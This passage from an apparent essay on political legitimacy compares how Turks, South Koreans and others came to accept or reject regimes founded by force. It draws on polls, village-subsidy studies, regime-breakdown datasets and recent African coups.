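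The ethnic divide is much deeper than the religious one. Halpin and colleagues found that "being a Turk" was very important to 61 per cent of voters for Erdoğan's party and 54 per cent of CHP voters, but to only 14 per cent of HDP voters. Bianet's *Kurdish Barometer* reports that 61 per cent of 1,492 Kurds surveyed wanted Kurdish to be an official language, which the constitution rules out. Duvar English's *Majority of Kurds discriminated against because of their identity in Turkey* reports that young people and students embraced a Kurdish identity more than average. Generational replacement has not been enough to win acceptance here, because young Kurds do not remember the caliphate or the revolts of the 1920s but do know how the state treats their language.

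In *Exploring the roots and dynamics of Kurdish ethno-nationalism in Turkey*, Sarigil and Fazlioglu used survey data to test the common beliefs that economic improvement or shared religion would weaken Kurdish nationalism, and found support for neither. Kurds who thought the state discriminated against them were more likely to be nationalists, but this is a correlation, and committed nationalists may also be quicker to perceive discrimination.

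Religion may still offer common ground that the founding ideology took away. In a survey of 1,674 people, Kritik Bakış (2025) found that voters for Erdoğan's party, the far right and the main pro-Kurdish party all named Islam most often as what holds society together. Atatürkists were more likely to name common history and citizenship. They were also less supportive of the government's peace talks with the PKK, the Kurdish group that had fought the state since 1984. In a September 2025 poll reported by Turkish Minute, 76 per cent of conservatives backed the talks, compared with 37 per cent of those who called themselves secular or Atatürkist.

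## South Korea since Park Chung-hee: the evidence of polls and village subsidies

South Koreans who dislike Park Chung-hee can safely say so in public, unlike Turks who dislike Atatürk, and many do. This makes polls about Park easier to trust. Researchers have also compared how much money his government gave villages in the 1970s with how those areas voted, in one case 33 years after his death.

### From coup to assassination

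On 16 May 1961 Park, a major general, led a few thousand soldiers into Seoul and overthrew the elected government of Chang Myon. That government had taken office nine months earlier, after student protests drove out the autocratic president Syngman Rhee in April 1960.

The junta promised to restore civilian rule, and under American pressure Park left the army and ran for president in October 1963. He won 46.6 per cent of the vote to Yun Posun's 45.1 per cent, a margin of about 156,000 votes. The junta had barred many politicians from public life and had access to state money, so the result probably overstates his support. The economic boom had hardly begun, so the vote roughly measures how many people accepted him before he had delivered much.

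Park won more comfortably in 1967. He then changed the constitution so he could run for a third term, and beat Kim Dae-jung in 1971 by 53 per cent to 45. In October 1972 he declared martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and introduced a new constitution. He called it Yushin, the Korean form of the word the Japanese use for the Meiji Restoration. Officially, 91.5 per cent of voters approved it in a referendum, but under martial law nobody could campaign against it. The Yushin constitution abolished direct presidential elections and term limits, and it let Park choose a third of the Assembly and rule by emergency decree. One decree made it a crime to criticize the constitution. In April 1975 the government hanged eight men for a supposed communist plot, less than a day after the Supreme Court upheld their sentences. A court acquitted them in 2007.

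Income per person rose from less than $100 a year in 1961 to about $1,700 in 1979. Much of this increase was inflation, but the average South Korean was still three to four times as well off in real terms.

The Assembly election of December 1978 suggests that growth alone did not make people accept Park's government. The economy had grown by more than 10 per cent in each of the previous three years, yet the main opposition party won slightly more votes than Park's party, 32.8 per cent against 31.7. Prices were rising fast, and the government had recently introduced an unpopular sales tax. In October 1979 protests broke out in Busan and Masan, in Park's home region, and on 26 October the head of his intelligence agency shot him dead at dinner.

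These events mostly support Beetham's argument that military governments cannot become legitimate. Park evidently did not think taking power as a soldier was enough, because he kept seeking votes and later rigged the rules when he might lose. South Koreans have judged him much more kindly since his death.

### What the polls ask

In November 2025 Gallup Korea telephoned 1,000 adults and asked whether each former president had done many good things or made many mistakes. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Tops List as "Worst President Ever," Who Was Rated the Best?*, 62 per cent said Park had done many good things. Only Roh Moo-hyun, a liberal who governed from 2003 to 2008, did better, with 68 per cent. Kim Dae-jung, who became president in 1998, had 60 per cent.

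Park looks less popular in a spring 2024 Gallup Korea poll, which asked 1,777 people aged 13 and over to name their favourite president. *The Most Popular President Among Koreans is Roh Moo-hyun*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that 31 per cent chose Roh, 24 per cent Park and 15 per cent Kim Dae-jung.

The two results differ mainly because respondents in 2025 could approve of as many presidents as they liked. The positive answers for the top three add up to 190 per cent. In 2024 people could name only one president, so anyone who chose Roh or Kim could not also choose Park. If 62 people in 100 think Park did many good things, and 24 of them also name him as their favourite, the other 38 approve of his record but prefer someone else or have no favourite. The 2024 figure is therefore closer to a count of Park's devotees, while the 2025 figure reflects a broader judgement of what he did.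 Neither figure measures whether people think he had any right to rule. Someone who admires his steel mills and motorways but considers the Yushin constitution a crime has to weigh one against the other to answer.

Other polls give different rankings. *노무현·이재명 아니었다* (손 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the company ResearchView that put Park first with 34.5 per cent, ahead of the current president, Lee Jae-myung, with 23.4 and Roh with 14.4. That autumn, interviewers for the National Assembly Research Service visited 6,084 adults at home and asked them to rate twelve presidents from 0 (strong dislike) to 100 (strong liking). *진보도 보수도 50점 넘겼다* (김 2026) gives Roh an average of 58.1 and Park 55.5. Park's rank depends heavily on who asks and how, but he comes first, second or third in all of these polls.

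Park's reputation has also depended on people's opinion of later governments. *Dictatorial Consensus* (Cansfield 2018) cites a newspaper survey from 1997, the year of the Asian financial crisis, in which 75.9 per cent chose Park as the most competent president in the country's history. Only 3.7 per cent chose the incumbent, Kim Young-sam. In a 2015 Gallup Korea poll, 44 per cent called Park the best president since 1945. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but the 1997 result surely reflects disappointment with Kim as well as admiration for Park.

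Park is most popular with older South Koreans, the opposite of what we would expect if generational replacement explained his popularity. In the 2024 poll he came first only among people aged 60 and over, and Roh led in every younger group. The youngest of those over-60s were about 15 when Park died, so nearly all of them grew up under him, and his admirers are clearly not mainly people who know him only from books. Cansfield cites research suggesting that growing up under Park left many older people with a preference for strong leaders. Older South Koreans are also more conservative, and a single poll cannot separate the effect of having lived under Park from the effect of age.

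### Money for villages

From 1970 Park's government ran the New Village Movement, a campaign to improve the countryside. It first gave each of about 33,000 villages the same amount of cement, which they used for roads, bridges, wells and similar projects. The next year it gave more cement, and some steel, only to the villages that had made good use of the first delivery.

*In Strongman We Trust*, by Hong, Park and Yang, tests whether a dictator's spending can win lasting support. It compares the subsidies that townships (groups of villages) received in the 1970s with their later votes. Townships that got more money voted more heavily for Park Chung-hee's party in the next election, and for his daughter, Park Geun-hye, when she won the presidency in December 2012.

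Hong and colleagues conclude that the 2012 votes reflected villagers' continuing loyalty to Park, having tested two other explanations. One was that the money had made some villages richer and their people were still grateful. However, satellite images of lights at night, a common measure of economic activity where income figures are missing, showed less activity in the villages that had received more money than in others. The other was that the programme had left behind stronger communities, but the researchers found no more social capital (trust and cooperation among neighbours) in these villages than in other rural villages.

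This conclusion is less certain because the government did not hand out the money at random. Villages that could organize to build a bridge in 1971 may already have been friendlier to the state. Poorer places today also tend to have older voters, and exit polls in 2012 suggested that about seven in ten people over 60 voted for Park Geun-hye. The study's case therefore depends on how well it compares villages that were alike to begin with.

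The subsidies also cannot have decided the 2012 election. Park Geun-hye won by 51.6 per cent to 48, and fewer than one in five South Koreans lived in rural townships. Even if the subsidies had raised her share by five points in all of them, they would have added less than one point to her national share.

If the finding is right, performance may have earned Park his support, but by 2012 the support no longer depended on it. These villagers had benefited from his government, and their votes in the 1970s may have been an ordinary response to that. The benefit had gone by 2012, so their support had turned into something like Easton's diffuse support, the goodwill that outlasts results, although it was directed at Park and his family rather than at a set of rules. The paper suggests that it lasted because many rural people felt neglected after democratization and remembered Park as the leader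 who had paid attention to them.

Ideology is another possible explanation, because the movement was also a campaign of persuasion. Sonn and Gimm, in *South Korea's Saemaul (New Village) movement*, describe how the state used village leaders, part civilian and part official, to teach farmers its ideas about development. Cansfield goes further, arguing that Park first won people over to a shared national identity and that support based on growth came later. The election results do not fit that order well. Park barely won in 1963, and his party lost the popular vote in 1978 after years of intensive propaganda.

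### When village loyalty lapsed

*Shadow of Authoritarian Patronage* (Hong, Park and Yang 2025), a follow-up study by the same researchers, suggests that the villages' loyalty was less steady than the 2012 result implies. It examines the village leaders whom the government brought to a training centre near Seoul between 1972 and 1979. Each village had to choose one man and one woman as leaders, but only about half of the villages had a man who received the training. The men's course usually lasted 11 days, with a timetable from 5:50 a.m. to 11 p.m. Nearly a third of the time went on the "New Village Spirit", and the trainees watched anti-communist films and discussed what they had done for the nation. Afterwards the centre kept in touch with them through letters, magazines and visits to their villages.

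The researchers collected the names and addresses of 26,808 trainees from graduation albums and matched more than 95 per cent of them to townships. For each legislative election, they estimated a model that in simplified form is

ruling party's vote share = *β* × *T* + previous vote share + county effect + controls

where *T* is the number of trained leaders per 1,000 voters. The county effect means that the model compares only townships within the same county. This matters because since the 1980s the south-east has tended to vote for Park's political heirs and the south-west against them. After democratization, the "ruling party" in the model is the party that inherited the dictatorship's organization, which stayed in power for another ten years.

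| Election | Who governed | Did townships with more trained leaders favour the ruling party? |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Park | Yes |
| 1981, 1985 | Chun Doo-hwan, a second dictator | Yes |
| 1988 | Roh Tae-woo, after democratization | No |
| 1992 | Roh Tae-woo, after his party merged with two others | Yes |
| 1996 | Kim Young-sam | No |

Officials tended to pick leaders from successful villages for training, which could bias the result, but the researchers found that earlier votes did not predict who went. The effect came entirely from the male trainees.

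Hong and colleagues explain the pattern as an exchange in which villagers supported the ruling party as long as they expected it to look after them. Villagers were unsure of this in 1988, regained confidence when the merger strengthened the party, and lost it again when the government opened the country to farm imports. The share of agricultural products open to import rose from 16 per cent in 1985 to 94.5 per cent in 1995, despite violent protests by farmers.

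This looks more like small-scale elite co-optation than acceptance, since the support stopped when the rewards did. It is hard to reconcile with unwavering loyalty to Park. The researchers suggest that affection for him lay dormant until his daughter ran for president. That is plausible, but the two studies also measure different things. One covers money and a presidential election with a Park on the ballot, while the other covers trained leaders and legislative elections with mostly ordinary politicians as candidates. Villagers may have supported the party in exchange for rewards while regarding Park himself as a hero.

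### Why Chun got so little credit

Chun Doo-hwan is a useful comparison with Park because he was also a general who seized power and presided over fast growth. He took control of the army in a coup on 12 December 1979 and extended martial law to the whole country the following May. When people in the south-western city of Gwangju protested, paratroopers beat and shot them, and the city rose in revolt. Soldiers had killed more than 150 civilians by the time they retook the city ten days later, and some estimates are much higher. Chun then ruled until early 1988.

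Under Chun, income per person rose from about $1,700 in 1980 to about $3,500 in 1987. In real terms, it grew about as fast each year as it had under Park. Chun also cut inflation from nearly 30 per cent in 1980 to about 3 per cent within three years and kept it low, whereas under Park it was above 10 per cent in most years. Yet in Gallup Korea's 2025 poll, 68 per cent said Chun had made many mistakes, and his scores in the National Assembly Research Service's 2026 survey are far below Park's. The table includes Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative who was president from 2022 to 2025.

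| Average score out of 100, 2026 | Park | Chun | Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 55.5 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| Conservatives | 65.2 | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| Centrists | 53.3 | 34.0 | 33.3 |
| Progressives | 46.3 | 28.6 | 27.7 |

Party politics explains little of the gap between Park and Chun, which is about 21 points among conservatives, 19 among centrists and 18 among progressives.

The most obvious explanation for Chun's poor rating is the killing of civilians in Gwangju. Park's government tortured and executed opponents, but it never killed so many civilians in one city in so short a time. Gwangju and the surrounding Jeolla provinces have only about a tenth of the country's population, so the killings must have turned people elsewhere against Chun too, especially as the full story came out after 1987.

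Park also started from a much lower level of income. People may give a ruler more credit for ending hunger than for making an industrialized country richer, even if incomes grow equally fast. If so, Park should be most popular with those who remember the 1950s. His popularity among the over-60s loosely fits this, but only people in their mid-seventies or older in 2024 could remember much of that decade, and the published age groups do not separate them from the rest of the over-60s.

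Chun later stood trial, which Park never did. In 1995 prosecutors declined to charge him, arguing that the courts could not punish a successful coup. After a public outcry, the National Assembly passed a special law, and in 1996 a court sentenced him to death for mutiny, treason and corruption. An appeal court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and he received a pardon in 1997. The trial established in law that his coup was a crime, but it can hardly have created the public's hostility to him, since huge crowds had already demonstrated against him in June 1987.

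Roh Tae-woo's reputation also suggests that the trial was not decisive. He sent troops into Seoul to support Chun's coup and stood trial beside him. But Roh agreed to free presidential elections in 1987 and won the first one. In the 2025 poll, 50 per cent said he had made many mistakes, a poor result but much better than Chun's.

Later events probably widened the gap between Park's and Chun's reputations. Park died in office, just before the recession of 1980, and conservative politicians, including his daughter, had reasons to praise him. Even Kim Dae-jung, whom Park's agents had kidnapped in 1973, supported a memorial to Park during his own presidency. Chun lived until 2021 without apologizing for Gwangju, and his own political heirs disowned him. Popular films depicted the Gwangju killings and his coup.

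Chun also took power in different circumstances. In 1961 Park overthrew a weak government that had lasted less than a year. By 1980 South Koreans were richer and better educated, and they had already lived under one general for 18 years. Many expected Park's death to bring democracy, and Chun's seizure of power denied them that.

Two rulers are too few to separate these explanations, but the comparison does show that fast growth is not enough to make people approve of a ruler who took power by force. Chun was able to take over Park's network of supporters without gaining the affection people felt for Park. Villages with many of Park's trained leaders voted for Chun's party in 1981 and 1985. Chun's government kept much of Park's rural policy and promised farmers higher incomes.

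### Admiring Park without wanting his regime back

South Koreans can admire Park as a ruler and still reject his regime, and their constitution suggests that most of them do. In June 1987 mass protests forced Chun's government to accept direct presidential elections. The constitution voters approved that October limits presidents to one five-year term and removes the powers to dissolve the Assembly and rule by emergency decree, which Park had relied on. Its preamble honours the uprising of April 1960, which brought in the government Park overthrew, whereas the preambles to Park's constitutions had honoured his coup.

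The old rulers' heirs have since lost power under the new rules. In the 1997 presidential election the party descended from the dictatorship lost to Kim Dae-jung, whom a military court under Chun had sentenced to death, and it handed over power. In 2017 the Constitutional Court removed Park Chung-hee's daughter, Park Geun-hye, from the presidency over a corruption scandal, and she left office. Her father's reputation did not protect hers. In the 2025 poll 65 per cent of respondents said she had made many mistakes.

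President Yoon severely tested the constitution on the night of 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. No president had declared martial law since Chun's time. Yoon's decree banned all political activity, much as Park's had in 1972. Crowds gathered outside the building while members climbed fences to get in. Within three hours the 190 members present, out of 300, had voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

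The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025. It attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly, according to 이 (2026), in *12·3 국회 지킨 시민들이 돌아본 2년*. One man who went to the Assembly that night said he was afraid of arrest but thought a larger crowd would be safer. As in Kuran's theory of protest, each new arrival lowered the risk for the next, which here helped the opposition. A court has since sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection, and the government has made 3 December a national day of popular sovereignty, as 한 and 김 (2026) report in *헌정질서 정상화·내란청산 진행형*.

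Park's admirers did not generally transfer their approval to Yoon. Conservatives gave Park 65 points out of 100 in 2026 but gave Yoon only 43, slightly less than they gave Chun. In the 2025 poll, 77 per cent of all respondents said that Yoon had made many mistakes, and 12 per cent that he had done many good things. But his ratings would probably have been low in any case, because he was already very unpopular before he declared martial law, he had overseen no economic miracle, and his attempt failed. The crowds and the hesitant soldiers are therefore better evidence than the polls.

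South Koreans opposed martial law but still trusted the army. *South Korea Restores Trust, Realigns Foreign Relations* (Vigers and Barberis Canonico) reports that 70 per cent had confidence in the military in 2025. People seem to have distinguished the army's role in defending the country from its involvement in deciding who governs.

Support for democracy is less solid than the events of that night suggest. *대통령 중임제 선호 낮아져* (이, 2026) reports a National Assembly Research Service survey in which 57 per cent said that democracy is always better than any other system, 28 per cent that dictatorship can sometimes be better, and 15 per cent that it does not matter. If this survey and the 2025 poll reached similar people, at least 19 per cent of adults must both approve of Park's record and think democracy always better, because the two shares, 62 and 57 per cent, add up to 119. The true overlap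 is probably much larger. Still, some of those who said dictatorship can sometimes be better may have Park in mind. On presidential terms, 59 per cent preferred a single term, including a narrow majority of those who approved of the current president.

A small minority still defends what Yoon did. A study of about 4,000 videos from 11 conservative YouTube channels found that the channels regularly linked the defence of martial law to claims of election fraud. After a shortage of ballot papers in the local elections of June 2026, protesters blockaded a counting centre in Seoul and put up signs saying Yoon had been right. A few dozen were still there in December. One, aged 74, told a reporter that martial law had been legal because the constitution gives the president the power to declare it.

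## Regimes that failed to win acceptance and comparisons across countries

Chun Doo-hwan also presided over fast growth but did not gain Park Chung-hee's reputation, which suggests that growth alone does not explain it. Testing the other explanations of acceptance also requires looking at governments that failed to win it.

### Why five successes cannot identify a cause

Suppose a historian finds that most regimes that began by force and later won acceptance had co-opted the old elite. This finding matters only if the regimes that people rejected co-opted the old elite less often. For example, imagine 100 regimes founded by force, of which people came to accept 20 and rejected 80. Suppose 80 per cent of the accepted regimes and 70 per cent of the rejected ones co-opted elites.

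| Invented figures | Co-opted elites | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Rejected | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| All | 72 | 28 | 100 |

A regime picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of being an accepted one. Learning that it co-opted elites raises the chance only slightly, to 16 in 72, or 22 per cent. But if just 20 per cent of the rejected regimes had co-opted elites, the same information would raise the chance to 16 in 32, or 50 per cent. Only the rejected regimes differ between the two cases, and a study of five successes leaves them out.

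### Three governments that failed

Japan annexed Korea in 1910 and ruled it for 35 years. Economic historians generally estimate that output per person grew by about 2 per cent a year until the late 1930s, although much of the gain went to Japanese settlers and Korean landlords. Japan offered titles to 76 Korean nobles and hired thousands of Koreans as policemen and clerks. Even so, in March 1919 perhaps a million people demonstrated for independence, and soldiers and police killed hundreds or, by some estimates, thousands of them. The governor-general could make law by decree, so Koreans had no constitutional protection, and those living in Korea elected nobody to the parliament that Japan's 1889 constitution had created.

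By 1940 Korea could have looked loyal. Mass protest was rarer after 1919, and when the government pressed Koreans to adopt Japanese-style family names in 1940, about 80 per cent of households registered one within six months. But when Japan surrendered in August 1945, crowds burned Shinto shrines within days, and Koreans soon took back their old names. Generational replacement was well advanced by then, since everyone under 35 had been born under Japanese rule.

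The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, lost them to Germany in 1941 and had retaken most of their territory by the end of 1944. It deported about 90,000 people in March 1949 alone, and partisans kept fighting in the forests into the 1950s. The three republics later became some of the richest in the Soviet Union, and many local people made careers in the Communist Party. The Soviet constitution formally allowed each republic to secede.

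By the time Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed repression in the late 1980s, few people who had been adults in 1940 were still alive. In August 1989 between one and two million people, out of a population of about eight million, formed a human chain across the three Baltic republics to demand independence. That December the Lithuanian Communist Party broke with Moscow, as one would expect of a co-opted elite whose patron was losing power. In votes held in early 1991, independence won 90 per cent in Lithuania, 78 per cent in Estonia and 74 per cent in Latvia. Nearly two thirds of Latvia's whole electorate voted yes, although ethnic Latvians were only about half of the population, so some Russian speakers must have voted for independence too.

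In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet overthrew the elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, in September 1973. His government killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people. Many business owners, judges and conservative politicians supported him. The economy shrank by about 14 per cent in 1982 and then recovered strongly. Pinochet's 1980 constitution required a plebiscite on whether he should stay for another eight years, and in 1985 the constitutional court ruled that an independent tribunal had to supervise it. He lost the plebiscite in October 1988 by 56 per cent to 44, in a year when the economy grew by about 7 per cent. The other commanders refused to help him overturn the result, and he left the presidency in 1990.

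| | Japanese rule in Korea | Soviet rule in the Baltic states | Pinochet's Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 35 years | 47 years after 1944 | 16 years |
| Growth | Yes, but unevenly shared | Yes, slower from the 1970s | Deep slump, then a boom |
| Co-opted elites | Nobles, landlords, police | Local communists | Business, judges, the political right |
| Constitution that bound the ruler | No | Only on paper | Yes, by 1988 |
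| How it ended | Defeat in war | Independence movements | A lost plebiscite |

Soviet rule in the Baltic states had time, growth and a co-opted elite but still did not win acceptance, so these three together are not enough. They may still help, since a regime without them might have failed sooner. Constitutionalization is harder to judge, because Chile's constitutional rules worked as they should but led to Pinochet's removal.

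The Normans won acceptance in England even though they were foreign, so foreign rule alone does not explain the failures in Korea and the Baltic states. One difference is that the Normans settled in England and held their land under the same law as the English. Japan kept Koreans on separate family registers, which identified them as Korean however well they spoke Japanese. A second difference is that by the twentieth century schools and newspapers had given ordinary Koreans and Estonians a strong national identity.

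Chile is the least clear failure, because 44 per cent of voters wanted to keep Pinochet. In 2023 the polling firm CERC-MORI found that 36 per cent of Chileans thought the armed forces had been right to stage the coup, up from 16 per cent in 2013. Another 41 per cent said there is never a reason for a coup. Pinochet's performance cannot explain the rise, since he had been out of power for more than thirty years. The likely cause is anger about crime and later governments, much as disappointment with Kim Young-sam helped Park's reputation in 1997. José Antonio Kast, who has long defended Pinochet's government, won the presidency in December 2025 with 58 per cent of the vote. But he campaigned mainly on crime and immigration, so his victory is weak evidence of how Chileans view the 1973 coup.

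### Which regimes break down

Large datasets avoid the need to pick cases by hand. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, recorded how more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and colonies began and ended between 1789 and 2016. They define a regime as the rules, written or unwritten, for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. In simplified form, their model of the probability *p* that a regime breaks down in the following year is

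log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *aD* + *bD*² + *c* log(income) + *dG* + controls

where *D* is an index of electoral democracy from 0 to 1, income is output per person and *G* is its annual growth. The controls include population, region, year and the time since the last breakdown.

Across 16,435 country-years, they estimate *a* at 5.007, *b* at −8.198, *c* at −0.178 and *d* at −0.015. Doubling income therefore lowers the odds of breakdown by 12 per cent, since 2^(−0.178) is 0.88. If *G* is in percentage points, as the size of the coefficient suggests, one extra point of growth lowers the odds by 1.5 per cent. For the period since 1946, the reduction is about 4 per cent. Regime type matters much more. Compared with a complete autocracy, a regime that scores 0.3 on democracy has about twice the odds of breaking down, and one that scores 0.9 has about an eighth of the odds.

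These results give only modest support to the idea that performance keeps regimes in power. When the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries, the link with growth remained, but the link with income was no longer statistically significant. Income is most closely related to popular uprisings. Doubling it lowers the odds that an uprising will bring down a regime by 37 per cent, while its link with coups is too weak to distinguish from chance.

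That pattern might mean prosperity makes ordinary people more willing to accept a regime, but Djuve and colleagues point out that a richer government also has more money for repression and co-optation. They also suggest, citing Kuran, that an economic crisis can signal to opponents that it is time to act together, whatever people privately think of the regime.

The dataset measures how long regimes survive rather than whether people accept them, and a regime's breakdown does not always mean that people rejected it. Under the study's rules, a regime ends when a country with genuinely contested elections extends the vote from men to all adults, even if nearly everyone is content with both the old and new constitutions.

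The study also bears on whether time brings acceptance. Regimes tend to be most fragile when they are young. This could be because people gradually get used to them, or because weak regimes break down first and leave the strong ones behind. Suppose there are 50 weak regimes that each have a 20 per cent chance of breaking down every year, and 50 strong ones that each have a 2 per cent chance. In the first year, about 11 per cent of them break down. After ten years, only about 5 weak regimes and 41 strong ones remain, and the yearly rate has dropped to 4 per cent even though no regime has become stronger or more popular.

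About 20 per cent of the world's regimes broke down in 1848, but only 1 to 5 per cent did so in any year between 1880 and the First World War. Japan's new government spent most of its first half-century in that calm period, so its durability may have been partly luck.

### Revolutionary regimes that outlast disaster

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, examined why some autocracies survive famine, invasion and economic collapse. Of all 355 autocracies since 1900, they classed 20 as revolutionary, including those in China, Cuba, Iran and the Soviet Union. These regimes came to power irregularly, from outside the state, and then tried to transform society. Seventy-one per cent of them survived for thirty years or more, against 19 per cent of the other autocracies, and they broke down at barely a fifth of the yearly rate. They still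 lasted longer after the researchers controlled for income, growth, oil wealth and the type of autocracy.

Their explanation centers on war and has little to do with popular consent. A revolutionary government attacks powerful interests, which usually provokes a civil or foreign war. The war destroys some of these governments, as it did Cambodia's. Those that survive emerge with a united leadership, a loyal army and police, and no rival organizations that could lead an opposition. Most of these regimes also went through severe economic crises, so economic performance cannot explain why they lasted.

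A regime can survive for a long time without being accepted. The Soviet Union lasted 74 years, longer than almost any other modern autocracy, yet the Baltic states left as soon as they could. Levitsky and Way's result may reflect selection bias. A movement that can defeat a state from outside must already be unusually well organized, and that organization might have kept it in power even without a later war.

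None of the five cases is among the 20 regimes. The new rulers of Norman England, Augustan Rome and Japan all took power before 1900, too early to be included. Levitsky and Way exclude Atatürk's Turkey because state officials led its transformation from above, and they exclude every military coup, which rules out Park. Still, their findings suggest that Atatürk's government could have survived for some time whether or not people accepted it, because it also fought a war for its existence, built a loyal army and closed rival organizations.

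### Constitutions and elections after a seizure of power

Dictators often write constitutions, and these seem to help them stay in power. Albertus and Menaldo (2012), in *Dictators as Founding Fathers*, studied autocratic coalitions in Latin America from 1950 to 2002 and found that those that adopted constitutions and governed under them lasted longer. Coalitions that are already secure may be more likely to adopt constitutions, which would produce the same pattern. The result held when the researchers tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, a factor that affects whether a coalition adopts a constitution but should not otherwise affect its survival.

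They argue that a constitution reassures the group that put the dictator in power, at a time when nobody is sure what he will do next. It puts that group's rights in writing, which makes its members less likely to turn on him. This bargain among the rulers can prolong their rule without making the public more willing to accept it. It counts as constitutionalization only if somebody can enforce the rules, as Pinochet's fellow commanders did in 1988.

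In *The Stickiness of 'Bad' Institutions* (2020), Albertus and Menaldo find that many authoritarian constitutions in Latin America constrained elected governments long after the dictatorships had ended. Chile still uses an amended version of Pinochet's 1980 constitution. Voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023, but many disliked the particular drafts, so the results do not show that most Chileans endorse Pinochet's text.

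A coup leader can also hold an election. Grewal and Kureshi (2018), in *How to sell a coup*, write that he has to justify both his right to rule and the way he took power. Using data on military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014, they found that leaders who overthrew an elected government were less likely to hold elections, except where the country's ties to American military aid pushed them to. Park, who ran for president under American pressure, fits the exception. The study explains why some coup leaders hold elections, not whether voters accept them. Park could have lost in 1963, whereas a general's victory in an election he has arranged to win mostly shows that he controls the state.

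Researchers disagree about whether coups lead to democracy. In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 installed leaders who lasted, while most later ones led to competitive elections. They attribute the change largely to international pressure. But elections do not always remove the person who seized power. Cambodia held an election the year after its 1997 coup (Oxford University Press, 2016), yet Hun Sen, who led the coup, remained prime minister until 2023, and his son succeeded him.

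*Are coups good for democracy?*, by Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues, covers only coups against dictators. Such coups can leave the regime in place under a new leader, start a new dictatorship or bring democracy. In a plain-language account of the research, Wright, Geddes and colleagues conclude that coups lead to new dictatorships more often than to democracy. Their examples include the 2008 coup in Guinea, after which security forces killed scores of protesters in September 2009.

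The statistical result depends partly on whether researchers compare a country with itself across its whole history or compare the years within a single dictatorship, as Derpanopoulos and colleagues show in a reply to their critic Michael Miller. Both methods measure the type of government rather than its popularity, and a new democracy may be unpopular while a new dictatorship has many admirers.

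### African juntas as unfinished tests

Between 2020 and 2025 soldiers overthrew governments in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, often to cheers in the streets. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, argue that most people who welcomed the soldiers wanted them to leave soon. They draw on polls across the continent by Afrobarometer, a research network. About two thirds of Africans reject military rule, but 54 per cent would support a takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Most of those who support intervention want the army to hand over to an elected civilian government.

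Madagascar shows the same combination. Protests over water and power cuts began there in September 2025 and grew into demands for the president's resignation. The army took power the following month. *Les Malgaches rejettent le régime militaire, mais restent ouverts à une intervention* (Rafidimanana, 2025) reports that Malagasy people reject military rule but remain open to the army stepping in against abuses.

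People can therefore approve of a coup without accepting the regime that follows it, which fits Beetham's argument about military governments. The soldiers have mostly not behaved as their supporters hoped. Yekple and Mitkov cite a study which found that coup leaders between 2002 and 2020 typically transferred power after only 22 days. Since 2020, transitions have become much longer, and some juntas have stopped promising to leave.

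Opposition to military rule is also weakening. Afrobarometer's *International Day of Democracy*, published in September 2026, draws on 50,961 face-to-face interviews in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. According to Mattes, Peeraullee and Visser (2026), in *Africa*, 65 per cent of respondents rejected military rule, down 11 percentage points in a decade. Only 36 per cent both preferred democracy and rejected military, one-party and one-person rule. That share was 8 per cent in Mali, and in Gabon it had dropped by 37 points. Mattes and colleagues link the overall decline to worsening opinions of government performance, so civilian rulers' failures may be making military rulers easier to accept.

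Polling figures from countries under military rule are hard to interpret. Africa Confidential reports that opposition to military rule fell by 40 points in Mali and 36 in Burkina Faso, but says it is unclear how much of this is due to repression and social media campaigns. Burkina Faso's junta has abducted critics and forced some of them into the army, so people there may well answer pollsters cautiously. But fear of a junta cannot be the whole explanation for low opposition, because earlier polling also found little opposition in Tunisia, which has no junta. Wilton Park's *Popular support for democracy* (2024) lists Tunisia with Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger as countries where only a minority rejected military rule.

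These changes happened far too fast for generational replacement to explain them. If many Malians really accept their junta, the more likely reasons are relief at the departure of a discredited government, hope for better security, and propaganda. Support based on hope should weaken if security does not improve, so polls taken after several more years of military rule will be more informative.

In Gabon and Guinea, unlike the other countries in that list, the coup leaders have become elected presidents. In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema ended more than five decades of rule by the Bongo family in August 2023. Asiedu's *Guinea, Gabon, and the judicial certification of post-coup rule in Africa* describes how Oligui Nguema named loyalists to two thirds of the seats in parliament and chose all nine judges of the Constitutional Court. He won the presidential election of April 2025 with more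 than 90 per cent of the vote, and the court confirmed his victory.

In Guinea, General Mamady Doumbouya overthrew President Alpha Condé in 2021 and did not hold a presidential election until December 2025. Official results gave him more than 86 per cent, and the Supreme Court confirmed his seven-year term in January 2026. Doumbouya, who removed a president who had originally come to power in a democratic election, waited more than four years to hold one, while Oligui, who removed an entrenched dynasty, waited 20 months. This difference fits Grewal and Kureshi's finding, but two cases are too few to confirm the pattern.

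Asiedu thinks the courts' approval mattered because it turned men who had seized power into constitutional presidents whom foreign governments could recognize. He says the judges checked whether the votes had followed legal procedures, but not whether the competition was fair. Their rulings did not require either president to do anything he disliked. Voters may also have doubted the process. In Afrobarometer's *Africans want elections but don’t trust electoral management bodies* (2026), 74 per cent of people across 38 countries wanted to choose their leaders through honest elections, but only 38 per cent trusted the body that runs them.

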